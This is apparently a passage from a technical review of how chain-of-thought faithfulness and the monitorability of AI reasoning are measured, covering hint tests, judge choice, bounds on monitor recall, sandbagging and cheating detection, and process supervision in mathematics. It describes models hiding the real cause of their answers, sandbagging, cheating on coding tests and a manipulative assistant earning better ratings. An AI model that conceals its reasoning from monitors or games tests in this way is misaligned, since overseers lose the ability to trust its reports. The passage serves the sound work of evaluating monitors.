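DeepSeek ranks first on F1 and phi, and Gemini ranks last. Gemini and DeepSeek tie on area, and Qwen is last. If Gemini switched as often as Qwen but disclosed cues just as readily as it does now, its F1 would rise to 50% and its phi to 0.44. Its area would not change, so area is the fairest of the three for comparing how readily models disclose cues. But area doesn't measure how far a reader can trust a particular disclosure, because that depends on how often the influence occurs.

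### What the judge counts as a disclosure

Rankings can also change when a different judge measures the same rate. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran three classifiers on 10,276 answers that 12 open models had switched after a cue. The first looked for 38 word patterns, such as a reference to what the professor suggested, and found disclosure in 74.4% of the answers. The second passed any answer without such a pattern to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the cue served as a reason for the answer and found disclosure in 69.7%.

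Changing the classifier affected some models more than others. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the second classifier, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth with the second classifier and third with Claude.

The gap in rates was widest on cues that appeal to someone's opinion, where the second classifier found disclosure in 97.3% of answers and Claude found it in 53.9%. In a typical case, the model notes that a professor suggested B and then writes that its own analysis also leads to B. A search for words counts this as disclosure, but Claude doesn't, because the reasoning presents the professor's view as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible. However, every answer in the data had changed to match the cue, so reasoning that treats the professor's view as incidental probably misstates the cause. The stricter count is therefore better for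 an evaluator who wants to know whether readers would learn the real reason. Without human labels, the study can't show how often Claude applied that standard correctly.

This is a different problem from the reversal in the professor test. Young's three figures all estimate P(disclosed | influenced), with the same denominator but different definitions of "disclosed". Moving from recall to precision keeps the definition and changes the denominator. The two problems can combine, because a lenient judge will also find more disclosures among unswitched answers, which may lower precision even as recall rises. Young's data can't be used to test this because it contains only switched answers. Precision would probably vary a good deal between these models anyway, since on the same questions and cues MiniMax-M2.5 switched 554 times and Qwen3.5-27B switched 1,308 times.

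The choice of judge can change the ranking of cues as well as models. With Claude as the judge, *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study, found that models disclosed opinion cues less often than any other type except reminders of their own earlier answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords instead and found that opinion cues were the most openly acknowledged type. That study also searched the model's private reasoning and its final answer separately. Both mentioned the opinion in 58.8% of cases and neither did in 2.4%. In the remaining cases only one did, so a reader who checked only the other would miss it.

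Some researchers define disclosure as more than mentioning the cue. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the share of cue-following answers in which the reasoning records a decision to act on the cue. A model that notes a user's preference and then simply endorses it would fail this test, even though it mentioned the cue.

### Clues that take reasoning to use

Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were too easy to require a chain of thought, and suggested that it might be harder for models to leave out their real reasons on more demanding tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested this idea by making the cue harder to use.

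In METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, models attempted mathematics problems they had failed in all ten earlier trials. The answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue in its prompt. The researchers wrote 131 clues, some simple and some complex. One complex clue was an email about a brainteaser whose solution, plus four, was the answer. The researchers also measured how confidently each model could work out each clue without writing any reasoning. Three of Anthropic's original cues were trivial by this measure, because every model was at least 99% confident of the answer they indicated.

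METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that did require written reasoning and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This result is much more reassuring than Anthropic's, but METR used a looser definition of faithfulness. A run passes if the reasoning shows every major step in working out the clue, even if the model never admits to using it. When METR required an explicit admission, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also used a rather unnatural prompt to make models use the clues in most runs, and notes that this prompt may have led them to mention the clues unusually often.

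Visible steps may be enough for monitoring. METR gave another model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used one. This detector caught 99.3% of runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. The second figure is more trustworthy than one based on unswitched answers, because METR took its negative cases from runs with no clue in the prompt. The detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, also depends on how many runs used a clue. If half did, 96% of flags would be correct. Precision would fall to 63% if 6% of runs used a clue, which is Gemini's switch rate for the professor cue, and to 21% if 1% did.

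A model can also need written reasoning to complete a task but not to be influenced by a particular detail. Bürger and colleagues tested this with medical diagnoses that models almost never got right without a chain of thought. They estimate that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, yet the models almost never acknowledged this influence in their reasoning. A model may need many written steps to interpret laboratory results but take account of the patient's sex without writing anything down. The researchers expect models to disclose an influence reliably only when processing it takes a long stretch of reasoning, as it probably did for METR's harder clues.

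Even then, the gain may be partial. Duzan and Stickland (2026) found in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* that making a cue require multi-step reasoning raised a monitor's detection rate on everyday choices from 12% to 51%, so the monitor still missed about half of the changed answers.

### Reasoning that carries a cue without naming it

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that omitting the cue does not by itself make reasoning unfaithful. They say a chain of thought compresses a much larger computation, so it can be incomplete and still reflect how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) is more sceptical, but it too treats disclosure rates as only part of what is needed to assess faithfulness.

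Zaman and Srivastava first ran the usual cue test on three small models, and their judge found no disclosure in at least 80% of the switched answers. The judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but it was weak at detecting disclosures, with a recall of 31% and a precision of 36%. These figures imply that about 16 in every 100 labelled cases contained a disclosure, and that the judge found 5 of them and wrongly flagged 9 other cases. A judge that never found a disclosure would have agreed with the humans more often, about 84% of the time. The researchers repeated their main comparisons using only reasoning that contained no words from the cue, and their conclusions held.

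The researchers then applied other tests to the chains of thought that had failed the cue test. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. Over 20% of the chains passed in many settings, and 60% passed in one setting. In another test, they trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test this way passed.

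Passing such a test is weaker evidence than it may appear. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had experts label chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful from visible signs, such as skipped steps. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared these labels with a measure of how much the answer depends on each reasoning step. By this measure, answers tended to depend more on the steps in chains labelled unfaithful. This is probably because a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, while one that is rationalising may not be able to. The finding may not fully apply to Zaman and Srivastava's first test, which removes all the steps rather than single ones. The expert labels are also limited, since nobody can observe the model's actual reasoning.

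Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each model's response to a question many times to estimate the chance that at least one of k switched answers would disclose the cue. With the professor cue and 16 switched answers, this chance rose to almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, but stayed below 50% for the other two. They see the rise as evidence that models often omit the cue for lack of room. But a model that disclosed the cue in a random 10% of its switched answers would also have an 81% chance of disclosing it at least once in 16. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random disclosure should produce similar growth for every type of cue, whereas the chance hardly rose for cues hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. That pattern would also appear if models almost never disclosed those cues. Either way, a user who reads one chain of thought needs the rate for a single answer.

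Their strongest evidence comes from separating the cue's effect through the written reasoning from its direct effect on the answer. They took reasoning that a model had written with the cue present but that did not mention it, and supplied it with the original question, without the cue. The model still gave the cued answer a higher probability than it did with its original reasoning. With the professor cue, this effect was statistically clear for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer rather than only justifying it afterward. But the omission matters just as much to someone trying to detect the cue's influence, because the reasoning can pass on the professor's opinion without any sign that a professor was involved.

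## Monitors of reasoning when the cause of an answer cannot be seen

Most of the cue tests above compare one answer without the cue to one answer with it, and treat a switch to the cued option as proof of influence. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model picks option B in 30 of 100 runs without a hint, and in 60 of 100 runs when the prompt hints at B. The hint clearly has an effect, but some of those 60 runs might have produced B without it, and nobody can tell which ones.

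It is hard to score a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and flags answers that the hint seems to have caused, because measuring its recall directly would require a list of the hint-caused answers, which nobody has. Yet recall is close to what researchers usually mean by "monitorability". *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, calls an agent monitorable to the extent that "it can be caught when it does something undesirable". It finds that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening in frontier models. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in the post *astra is hard to monitor*, uses the recall of a monitor that sees only the inputs and the chain of thought, and reports that this recall is lower than for earlier models.

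### The fewest answers the hint could have caused

Write p₀ for the rate of the hinted answer without the hint and p₁ for the rate with it, here 0.30 and 0.60. At most 30 in every 100 runs would have ended in B anyway, so the hint must have caused at least 30 of the 60 hinted answers. As a share of the hinted answers, this minimum is

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

which is 0.5 in the example. The true share may be higher, because a hint can also put a model off. If the model distrusts the hint in some runs and moves away from B, the hint must have caused more than 30 of the 60 to make up for those losses. In principle it could have caused all 60.

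Here, a hint "caused" the answer B if the model answers B with the hint and would not have answered B without it. A hint that only makes the model more confident in B doesn't count. The calculation assumes that the two sets of runs differ only in the hint, so the evaluator has to keep the model, the sampling settings and the grading the same.

### Bounds on causal recall

An evaluator can easily count the observed detection rate, D, which is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present. The more useful quantity is what Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, call causal recall, the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor flags. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a score that gives the monitor the benefit of the doubt. It divides the detection rate by the minimum caused share and caps the result at 1:

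capped score = min(1, D / R)

A monitor that flags 30 of the 60 hinted answers has a detection rate of 50% but a perfect score, because all 30 flags might be on answers that the hint caused.

Fu and colleagues show that this score is an upper bound on causal recall, and they add a lower bound. Both come from asking where the flags could have fallen. Suppose the hint caused exactly 30 of the 60 answers. In the best case, the monitor's 30 flags cover all 30 caused answers, and causal recall is 100%. In the worst case they all fall on the other 30, and causal recall is zero. If the monitor flags 48 answers, the uncaused ones can account for at most 30 of those flags. At least 18 must then be on caused answers, so causal recall is at least 18/30, or 60%. In general:

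max(0, (D + R − 1) / R) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, D / R)

If the hint caused more than the minimum share, the possible range only gets narrower, so the bounds still hold.

| Hinted answers flagged, out of 60 | Detection rate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 30% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 48 | 80% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 57 | 95% | 0.9 | 1 |

The last three monitors get the same capped score, although the first of them might have missed every caused answer. Running more tests wouldn't narrow the range, because it comes from not knowing what the model would have done in each run without the hint. Choosing a different hint can narrow it a lot. If the model never gives the hinted answer unprompted, R is 1 and both bounds equal the detection rate. Even with p₀ at 1% and p₁ at 60%, a detection rate of 50% puts causal recall between 49% and 51%. This is a good reason to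 use answers that are hard to guess, as METR did.

An evaluator could also assume that the monitor flags answers the hint caused at least as often as answers it didn't cause. Causal recall would then be at least as high as the detection rate, so the lower bound for the monitor with 30 flags would be 50% instead of zero. This assumption is plausible but can fail, because a model that worked out B on its own may mention that the hint agrees, while a model that followed the hint may not mention it.

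The same counts limit precision. Of the 48 flags, at least 18 are on answers the hint caused, so at least 37.5% are correct. If the hint never turns the model away from the hinted answer, it caused only 30 answers, and at most 62.5% of the flags are correct. A monitor with a perfect capped score could therefore be wrong about most of the hinted answers it flags.

### When the hint's strength changes the score

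The capped score also depends on how strongly the hint affects the model. If a hint raises the frequency of an answer from 30% to only 33%, R is 1/11, and a monitor that flags 3 of the 33 hinted answers gets a perfect score even though the lower bound is zero.

Suppose a monitor flags 40% of the hinted answers both before and after some training. The training makes the model less responsive to hints, so R falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The capped score then doubles from 0.5 to 1, while the lower bound falls from 0.25 to 0. An evaluator who reports only the capped score would conclude that the model had become much easier to monitor, even though the monitor flags the same share of hinted answers.

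*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) reports the capped score by itself, averaged over questions where the hint had a positive effect. Without a separate check on false alarms, a monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect score. The original proposal avoids this by multiplying the score by a measure of specificity.

### Training models to credit the hint

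Fu and colleagues used both bounds to test whether training can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Their training data pairs each task with a version that adds something to the prompt: relevant information, a suggested answer, pressure to answer wrongly, or an incentive to deceive. They trained separate copies of three models (Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral Small 3.2-24B) with each of three methods:

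- Supervised fine-tuning: a copy of the original model receives private instructions to explain how the added material affects its decision. The model then trains on a screened set of that copy's responses.
- Reinforcement learning: the model earns 4 points when its answer matches the target and its reasoning credits the added material. It loses 2 points when only one of these is true, and gets nothing when neither is.
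- On-policy self-distillation: the model writes its own reasoning, and a privately instructed copy of the original model provides feedback on each token.

Three other models served as monitors: Qwen3-32B, Llama3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. Three models, three methods and three monitors gave 27 comparisons between a trained model and its original, each averaged over 12 tasks from the MonitorBench benchmark. The researchers multiplied each bound on causal recall by specificity, here the share of runs without the target answer that the monitor did not flag. This gives an upper and a lower score, reported on a scale of 0 to 100.

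The upper score rose in all 27 comparisons. The lower score rose in 26 and fell by 0.21 points in the other. The gains varied a lot. Under GPT-OSS-120B, reinforcement learning raised Mistral's upper score from 45.8 to 76.3 and its lower score from 36.6 to 61.6. Under Qwen3-32B, self-distillation raised Qwen3.5-9B's upper score by only 0.01 points.

A rise in both scores doesn't show that causal recall improved, because the ranges before and after training may overlap. In 14 of the 27 comparisons, however, the lower score after training is above the upper score before it, so the product of causal recall and specificity must have risen, barring sampling error. Better specificity could account for some of that gain. The other 13 comparisons are compatible with no improvement.

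The two scores sometimes disagree on individual tasks. One task gives the model a suggested answer to a logic problem. After self-distillation, Qwen3.5-4B's upper score on this task rose by 12.45 points under GPT-OSS-120B, while its lower score fell by 6.22. An evaluator who looked only at the upper score would report a clear success. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the model responded less to the suggestion, which can push the bounds in opposite directions.

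Neither score penalises a model for wrongly crediting the hint when it gives the hinted answer, because specificity counts only runs with other answers. A model that credits the hint every time it gives the hinted answer would have a detection rate of 100%, so both bounds would be 1, which is its true recall. But if the hint caused only half of those answers, half of its explanations for them would be false. The reinforcement learning reward has the same gap, because the model earns its 4 points whether or not the added material changed the answer.

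One published example shows why this could matter. The model plays a product manager for a VPN app that is marketed as privacy-friendly but collects user data, and the added material warns that downloads may suffer if the manager doesn't highlight privacy. The original Qwen3.5-9B reasoned that it must refuse to put downloads first, then promoted privacy anyway. The monitors gave a positive verdict in 1 of 12 judgments of that reasoning. All three trained versions also promoted privacy, but their reasoning linked the choice to downloads or to following the prompt's instruction, and the monitors gave a positive verdict every time. The trained versions' reasoning is easier to flag, but it isn't clear that it is more accurate, because a model might promote privacy for an app with that marketing without any warning about downloads. Fu and colleagues say that higher scores don't establish better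 faithfulness.

The researchers trained the models to explain added material. They did not test whether the gains carry over to other kinds of monitoring, nor did they test models that were trying to avoid detection. OpenAI researchers published equivalent bounds in October 2026, the same month as this paper.

### Tests built on correct answers

Another kind of test avoids hints and uses problems with only a few possible routes to the answer. For example, a problem might ask how many steps it takes to get from 6 to 1 if each step halves an even number, or triples an odd number and adds one. The values have to be 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the answer is eight. If a model answers correctly, the evaluator infers that it worked through these values, and the monitor has to find evidence of them in the reasoning.

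These tests can measure a monitor's recall but not its specificity. Each correct answer counts as a case in which the model used a known route, but a wrong answer doesn't show that the model used no valid route, since it may have followed the right steps and slipped at the end. If a monitor finds a valid route in the reasoning behind a wrong answer, the evaluator can't tell whether that is a false alarm. A monitor that reports a valid route every time would therefore have perfect recall, and the tests couldn't detect the problem.

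A model can also answer correctly without using a route the evaluator listed. Suppose it answers 100 problems correctly, 90 by a listed route and 10 by a valid method the evaluator never thought of. If the monitor detects 81 of the 90 and correctly reports no listed route in the other 10, its true recall is 90%, but a test that infers a listed route from every correct answer gives 81%. This error could grow as models get better at finding new methods, and it would look like a loss of monitorability.

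Hint tests can measure specificity on runs without the hint, as METR did, and on runs with the hint that end in an answer other than the hinted one. The hardest negative cases are runs where the model gives the hinted answer but would have given it without the hint, and no hint test can identify these.

OpenAI also uses coding tasks with limits meant to be impossible to meet, such as a very short maximum length, and counts any run that passes all the tests as cheating. This labels every run, so the evaluator can calculate both recall and specificity, but some of the labels are wrong. When outside researchers recreated the length-limited tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 24 of 250 runs passed all the tests, and some of those were honest. In one, the model wrote a valid solution of 93 characters where the limit was 96. A monitor that correctly finds no cheating in such a run is scored as having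 missed cheating. Counting only clear cases of cheating raised the monitorability score by about 17 percentage points.

### F1 against sensitivity times specificity

Once an evaluator has both sensitivity (recall) and specificity, multiplying them gives a single score. OpenAI calls this g-mean², because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. Many studies of monitors report F1 instead. A February 2026 post, *CoT monitorability*, explains why the choice matters by writing F1 in terms of the misbehaviour rate, π:

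F1 = 2π × sensitivity / [π × (1 + sensitivity) + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

The post describes five hypothetical models that misbehave at different rates but are equally easy to monitor, with sensitivity and specificity both at 99%. F1 changes with the rate of misbehavior because it includes precision, while sensitivity times specificity stays the same.

| Misbehaviour rate | Sensitivity × specificity | F1 | Precision |
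| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 96% |
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 84% |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.66 | 50% |

The post gives an F1 of 0.33 for the model that misbehaves 1% of the time, but its own formula gives 0.66. Either way, F1 makes the best-behaved model look like the hardest to monitor. A useless monitor can also have a high F1. If a model misbehaves in 90% of runs, a monitor that flags every run has an F1 of 0.95, although its sensitivity times specificity is zero.

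Sensitivity times specificity is therefore the better measure for comparing how readable different models' reasoning is. The version with the capped score loses some of this advantage because R depends on how often the hinted answer occurs with and without the hint.

An operator who has just received a flag needs to know how likely it is to be correct, and the product doesn't measure that. The product is 0.98 in every row of the table, but a flag is almost certainly correct for the first model and no better than a coin toss for the last. The product also hides the balance between misses and false alarms. In the post's example, a monitor with 64% sensitivity and perfect specificity has the same product as one with 80% for both. If 1% of runs involve misbehaviour, every flag from the first monitor is correct, while only about 4% of the second monitor's flags are. But the second monitor catches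 more of the misbehaviour, so an evaluator should publish sensitivity and specificity separately.

A high product of sensitivity and specificity doesn't show that the reasoning determines the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tracked this product while training two small models with rewards for correct answers. Higher scores tended to go with more attention to the prompt, and often with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Since the hint is in the prompt, a model that relies heavily on the prompt might both follow the hint and mention it without using its reasoning much. The researchers warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability".

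The hint-based scores were checked by changing the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed too. The results mostly agreed with the scores for Qwen3-4B, but agreed less consistently for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, especially on general-knowledge tasks.

### Which problems pass the filter

Causal recall is undefined if the hint caused no answers, so evaluators must exclude problems on which it had no effect. Chance makes these hard to identify. Suppose a hint does nothing and the model picks B 30% of the time regardless. In 30 runs with the hint and 30 without, B might appear 12 times with it and 6 times without it, giving an apparent R of 0.5. A monitor that correctly finds no influence in the 12 hinted B answers would score zero. OpenAI's original method kept every problem with a positive estimated effect, and about half the problems with no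 true effect will pass that test by chance.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a false alarm about a model. One OpenAI test measures sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by hinting that the model should give a particular wrong answer. Late in a training run, the score dropped because the model had mostly stopped responding to the hint, and many of its wrong answers weren't the hinted ones. The test was penalising the monitor for failing to find sandbagging that wasn't there, which made it look as if the model had learned to hide its reasoning.

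Requiring a larger effect removes many of these problems, but creates a new bias if the evaluator uses the same runs to filter and score. The problems that pass will include many whose effects were overestimated by chance. This inflates R, which lowers the upper bound on causal recall and raises the lower bound, so the range looks narrower than it should.

Guan and colleagues use separate runs to filter problems and to score them. They sample each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, then randomly assign 60% of each set to filtering and 40% to scoring. A problem passes the filter if the hint's effect in the filtering runs is more than 1.96 times the standard error. They calculate the score from the other runs, so a lucky result in the filter can't inflate it. They still require a positive effect in the scoring runs, which leaves a little selection, but only roughly 1 in 80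 problems with no true effect should pass both steps. OpenAI doesn't report a score if fewer than 10% of problems qualify. In the sandbagging case, this rule excludes the results from about step 600 of training onwards, including the apparent drop.

Strict filtering can leave very little data. Outside researchers ran OpenAI's hint test on three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, smaller models trained on R1's outputs. The table shows the average share of problems that qualified across repeated resamplings of the runs.

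| Problem set | Problems | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 90 | 20% | 19% | 24% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 445 | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 500 | 5% | 3% | 3% |

Even these small subsets varied between resamples. On GPQA, 24 problems qualified for the 7B model in every resample, while another 169 qualified in only some.

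Each model also gets its own subset, which can distort comparisons between models. A hint is more likely to sway a model that is unsure of the answer, so a stronger model's subset may contain harder problems. Xiong and colleagues found lower scores on harder problems. A stronger model could therefore appear less monitorable than a weaker one even if both would score equally well on the same problems.

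One remedy is to compare models only on problems that qualify for all of them. Fu and colleagues did this for each original model and its trained versions. Wang and colleagues did it for a model that can pass text through the same layers a variable number of times, keeping only questions on which the hint had a positive effect at all three settings they tested. This makes the comparison fairer, but the shared set is even smaller and covers only problems on which every version responded to the hint.

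A shared set doesn't remove the effect of chance. Wang and colleagues used four runs per question. With four runs in each condition, a hint that has no effect on an answer given half the time would still appear to make that answer more frequent 36% of the time at one setting, and about 5% of the time at all three.

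## Correct answers and correct reasoning in process supervision

In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a reference, and a reader can check the written steps for mistakes. A good process here just means valid written reasoning, so unlike in the hint tests, evaluators don't have to work out what caused the answer. Researchers have combined the two checks in different ways, and this affects whether training on correct answers appears to teach models to reason.

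### Lucky answers in grade-school mathematics

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that large models solve more problems when prompted to write out their reasoning. They also read 50 chains of thought from Google's LaMDA 137B that ended in correct answers to GSM8K problems. They report one answer that was right by luck in the appendix, but two in the main text. In the appendix's example, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third go swimming and another third go inside to eat. The model calculated that a third is 12 and gave that as its answer, without subtracting the penguins that had left.

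Only one of the 50 correct answers was lucky, which puts P(G|S), the rate of good process given success, at 98%. With a sample this small, though, the true share of correct answers with flawed reasoning could be as high as about 10%. P(G|S) was high even though the model solved only 14% of the problems. Wei and colleagues thought luck was rare because a free-form number is hard to guess, and they expected more lucky answers on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

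They also read 50 chains with wrong answers, and 8% were correct apart from an arithmetic slip. Whether such chains count as good process greatly affects P(S|G). If a slip makes the reasoning invalid, almost every valid chain ends in a correct answer, more or less by definition. If it doesn't, 1,000 problems would give about 140 valid chains with correct answers and 69 with wrong answers, so P(S|G) would be 67%.

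*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K. The outcome-based method trained the model on its own solutions that reached the right final answer. The process-based method trained it on complete solutions written by people. Each trained model answered by majority vote over 96 attempts, and human raters looked for major mistakes in 200 of its solutions with the right final answer. The last column below shows the joint rate, calculated by multiplying the published rates.

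| Training | Correct answers | Flawed reasoning among correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning, among all problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome-based | 76.5% | 19.8% | 61% |
| Process-based | 77.7% | 11.4% | 69% |
| Process-based, then outcome-based | 79.8% | 12.1% | 70% |

The first two models have almost equal accuracy, but the process-based one has a clearly higher joint rate. In the third row, adding outcome-based training raised accuracy and the joint rate slightly, while P(G|S) fell slightly. The fall is too small to be statistically significant, but a larger one would lead evaluators using different rates to opposite conclusions about the training.

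The raters often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both raters found it, the flawed share is 7.9% for the outcome-based model and 4.8% for the process-based one. If one rater is enough, the shares are 31.7% and 18.0%. The outcome-based model does worse either way, but the size of the problem is very uncertain.

Uesato and colleagues measured reasoning mistakes only in solutions with correct answers, because wrong answers are easy to filter out when a reference answer is available. The remaining danger is a solution that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning, so P(G|S), the probability of good process given success, is the right rate for their purpose.

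They also trained two kinds of reward model to score solutions. An outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer was right, and a process reward model learns from human labels on each step. Using either kind to choose among the process-based model's 96 attempts reduced the flawed share from 11.4% to about 4%. The outcome reward model's scores agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had trained on (77%). The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because in other domains a bad process can improve the outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings.

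In 2023, OpenAI researchers compared process supervision with outcome supervision on the harder problems of the MATH data set, and process supervision did significantly better. They also released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels on reasoning steps. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems, but this is an outcome rate, so it doesn't show how many of the correct answers had valid reasoning.

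### Harder problems hide more faulty steps

Accuracy is a good stand-in for sound reasoning only when correct answers rarely come from faulty reasoning, and ProcessBench shows that this becomes common as problems get harder. It found faulty steps in 3.5% of correct-answer solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The share rose with difficulty for all twelve Qwen and Llama models that wrote the solutions, and no model was much worse than the rest.

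The exact figures for hard problems are less certain. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and could see reference solutions, but still often disagreed. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five gave the same verdict, which removed about 30%. If this filter removed 30% of the correct-answer solutions on Omni-MATH, the true flawed share could be anywhere from 36% to 66%. The annotators also counted a missing justification as an error, so some of the flawed solutions may contain no false statement.

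Researchers rarely publish all four counts, but Boye and Moëll (2025) give enough detail in *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* to reconstruct them. They gave 50 new problems to eight models, and Boye, an experienced teacher, checked all 400 answers and solutions by hand.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct solution | 190 | 6 | 196 |
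| Wrong solution | 21 | 183 | 204 |
| All | 211 | 189 | 400 |

Of the answers with correct reasoning, 97% were correct, which is P(S|G). Of the correct answers, 90% had correct reasoning, which is P(G|S). The paper reports the 21 lucky answers, which were correct despite wrong solutions, as 5% of all answers, but they make up 10% of correct answers. That share varies widely by model. All four of Mixtral's correct answers had wrong solutions, compared with two of o3-mini's 42.

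As Wei and colleagues expected, models sometimes reached the correct answer by luck when a question had only a few possible answers. This happened most often on a problem about whether the numbers 1 to 12 can be placed on the edges of a cube so that every face has the same total. Several models answered yes because the total for all six faces is divisible by six. That condition is necessary but not sufficient, and a complete solution has to give an arrangement that works.

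*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a higher rate for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. Claude, used as the judge, found flawed reasoning in 26% of the model's correct responses. The paper proposes ranking the correct responses with a process reward model and dropping the lower half before training. This removed 66% of the flawed responses, whereas dropping half at random would have removed 50%. Of every 100 correct responses, the filter keeps 50, about 9 of them flawed, so P(G|S) rises from 74% to 82%. It also discards about 33 of the 74 sound responses.

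Differences between studies are harder to interpret than differences within one, because studies use different models and differ in how strictly readers judged the reasoning. On GSM8K, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning is 2% to 4% in Wei and colleagues' sample, 3.5% in ProcessBench, and 11% to 20% for Uesato and colleagues' models without a reward model.

### Scoring reward models by answers or by steps

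Because human step labels are expensive, many developers estimate them by having a model continue a solution several times from a given step and checking how often it reaches the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations and, in one version, labelled a step correct if any of them succeeded. The chance of success after a step is an imperfect measure of whether the step is valid, because a capable model can recover from a faulty step and a weak one can fail after a valid step.

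The researchers trained process reward models on three kinds of labels and tested them in two ways. In the best-of-8 test, the reward model picks one of eight solutions and gets credit if that solution's final answer is right. In ProcessBench, the reward model has to find the first faulty step in a solution or report that there is none.

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
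| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judgments by a language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order reverses completely. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on continuations located the first error in 12% of flawed solutions, against 30% for the model trained on human labels. The best-of-8 test gives full credit for choosing a correct answer reached by flawed reasoning, so detecting the flaw doesn't raise a reward model's score, and rejecting the answer can lower it.

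The best-of-8 differences are small, though, and a simple majority vote did better than all three reward models, at 66.2%. A fourth model, trained on an older set of continuation labels, came last on both tests. The results show that best-of-8 accuracy is a poor guide to error detection, but not that better error detection makes a reward model worse at picking answers. Zhang and colleagues found a further sign of this in existing process reward models, which often gave their lowest score to the final-answer step, as if scoring the outcome.

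ProcessBench's F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, not of precision and recall. Like sensitivity times specificity, it is useful for comparing reward models but doesn't give the precision of their flags. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses ProcessBench and reports very low scores for a reward model trained on automatically generated step labels.

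### Pass@K and the joint rate

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each final answer and rewards the model if the answer is correct. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) notes that most training of this kind still gives no direct feedback on the reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more consistent on problems they could already solve.

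Much of the disagreement concerns Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem is correct. In a 2025 study, Yue and colleagues found that trained models did much better on a single attempt, but that their base models (the models before this training) overtook them as K grew. They concluded that the base models already contained all the correct reasoning, and that training made it more frequent but narrowed its range.

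Suppose a trained model always solves 90 of 100 problems with valid reasoning and never solves the other 10. Its base model answers each problem correctly in 10% of attempts, but on 30 of the problems only by luck. With one attempt per problem, the trained model leads by 90% to 10%. With 100 attempts, the base model gets at least one right answer on practically every problem and leads by about 100% to 90%. If an attempt also needs valid reasoning to count, the base model scores at most 70%, below the trained model's 90%.

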